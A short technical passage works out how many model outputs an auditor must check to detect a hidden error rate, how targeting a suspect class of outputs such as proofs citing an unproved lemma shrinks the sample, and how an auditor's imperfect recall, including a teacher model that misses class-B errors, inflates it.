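For a hidden error rate h of 2%, this gives 149 outputs, which is close to the approximation 3/h, or 150. The sample has to be 299 for a rate of 1% and 598 for 0.5%.

A sample of this size can detect a problem but cannot measure it well. If 3 of 149 outputs are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 6%. The errors are more informative than the rate because they show which class of outputs to examine next. If all three are proofs that rely on an unproved lemma, the developer can then sample only accepted proofs that cite a lemma. If 20% of those are wrong, 14 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding another error.

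The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An expert who recognises 80% of them would need to check 186 outputs instead of 149. Using the teacher as the auditor would save the cost of an expert, but if the hidden errors are all in class B and the teacher catches only 10% of them, it would need to check about 1,500 outputs, and if it never catches them, no sample would be large enough.
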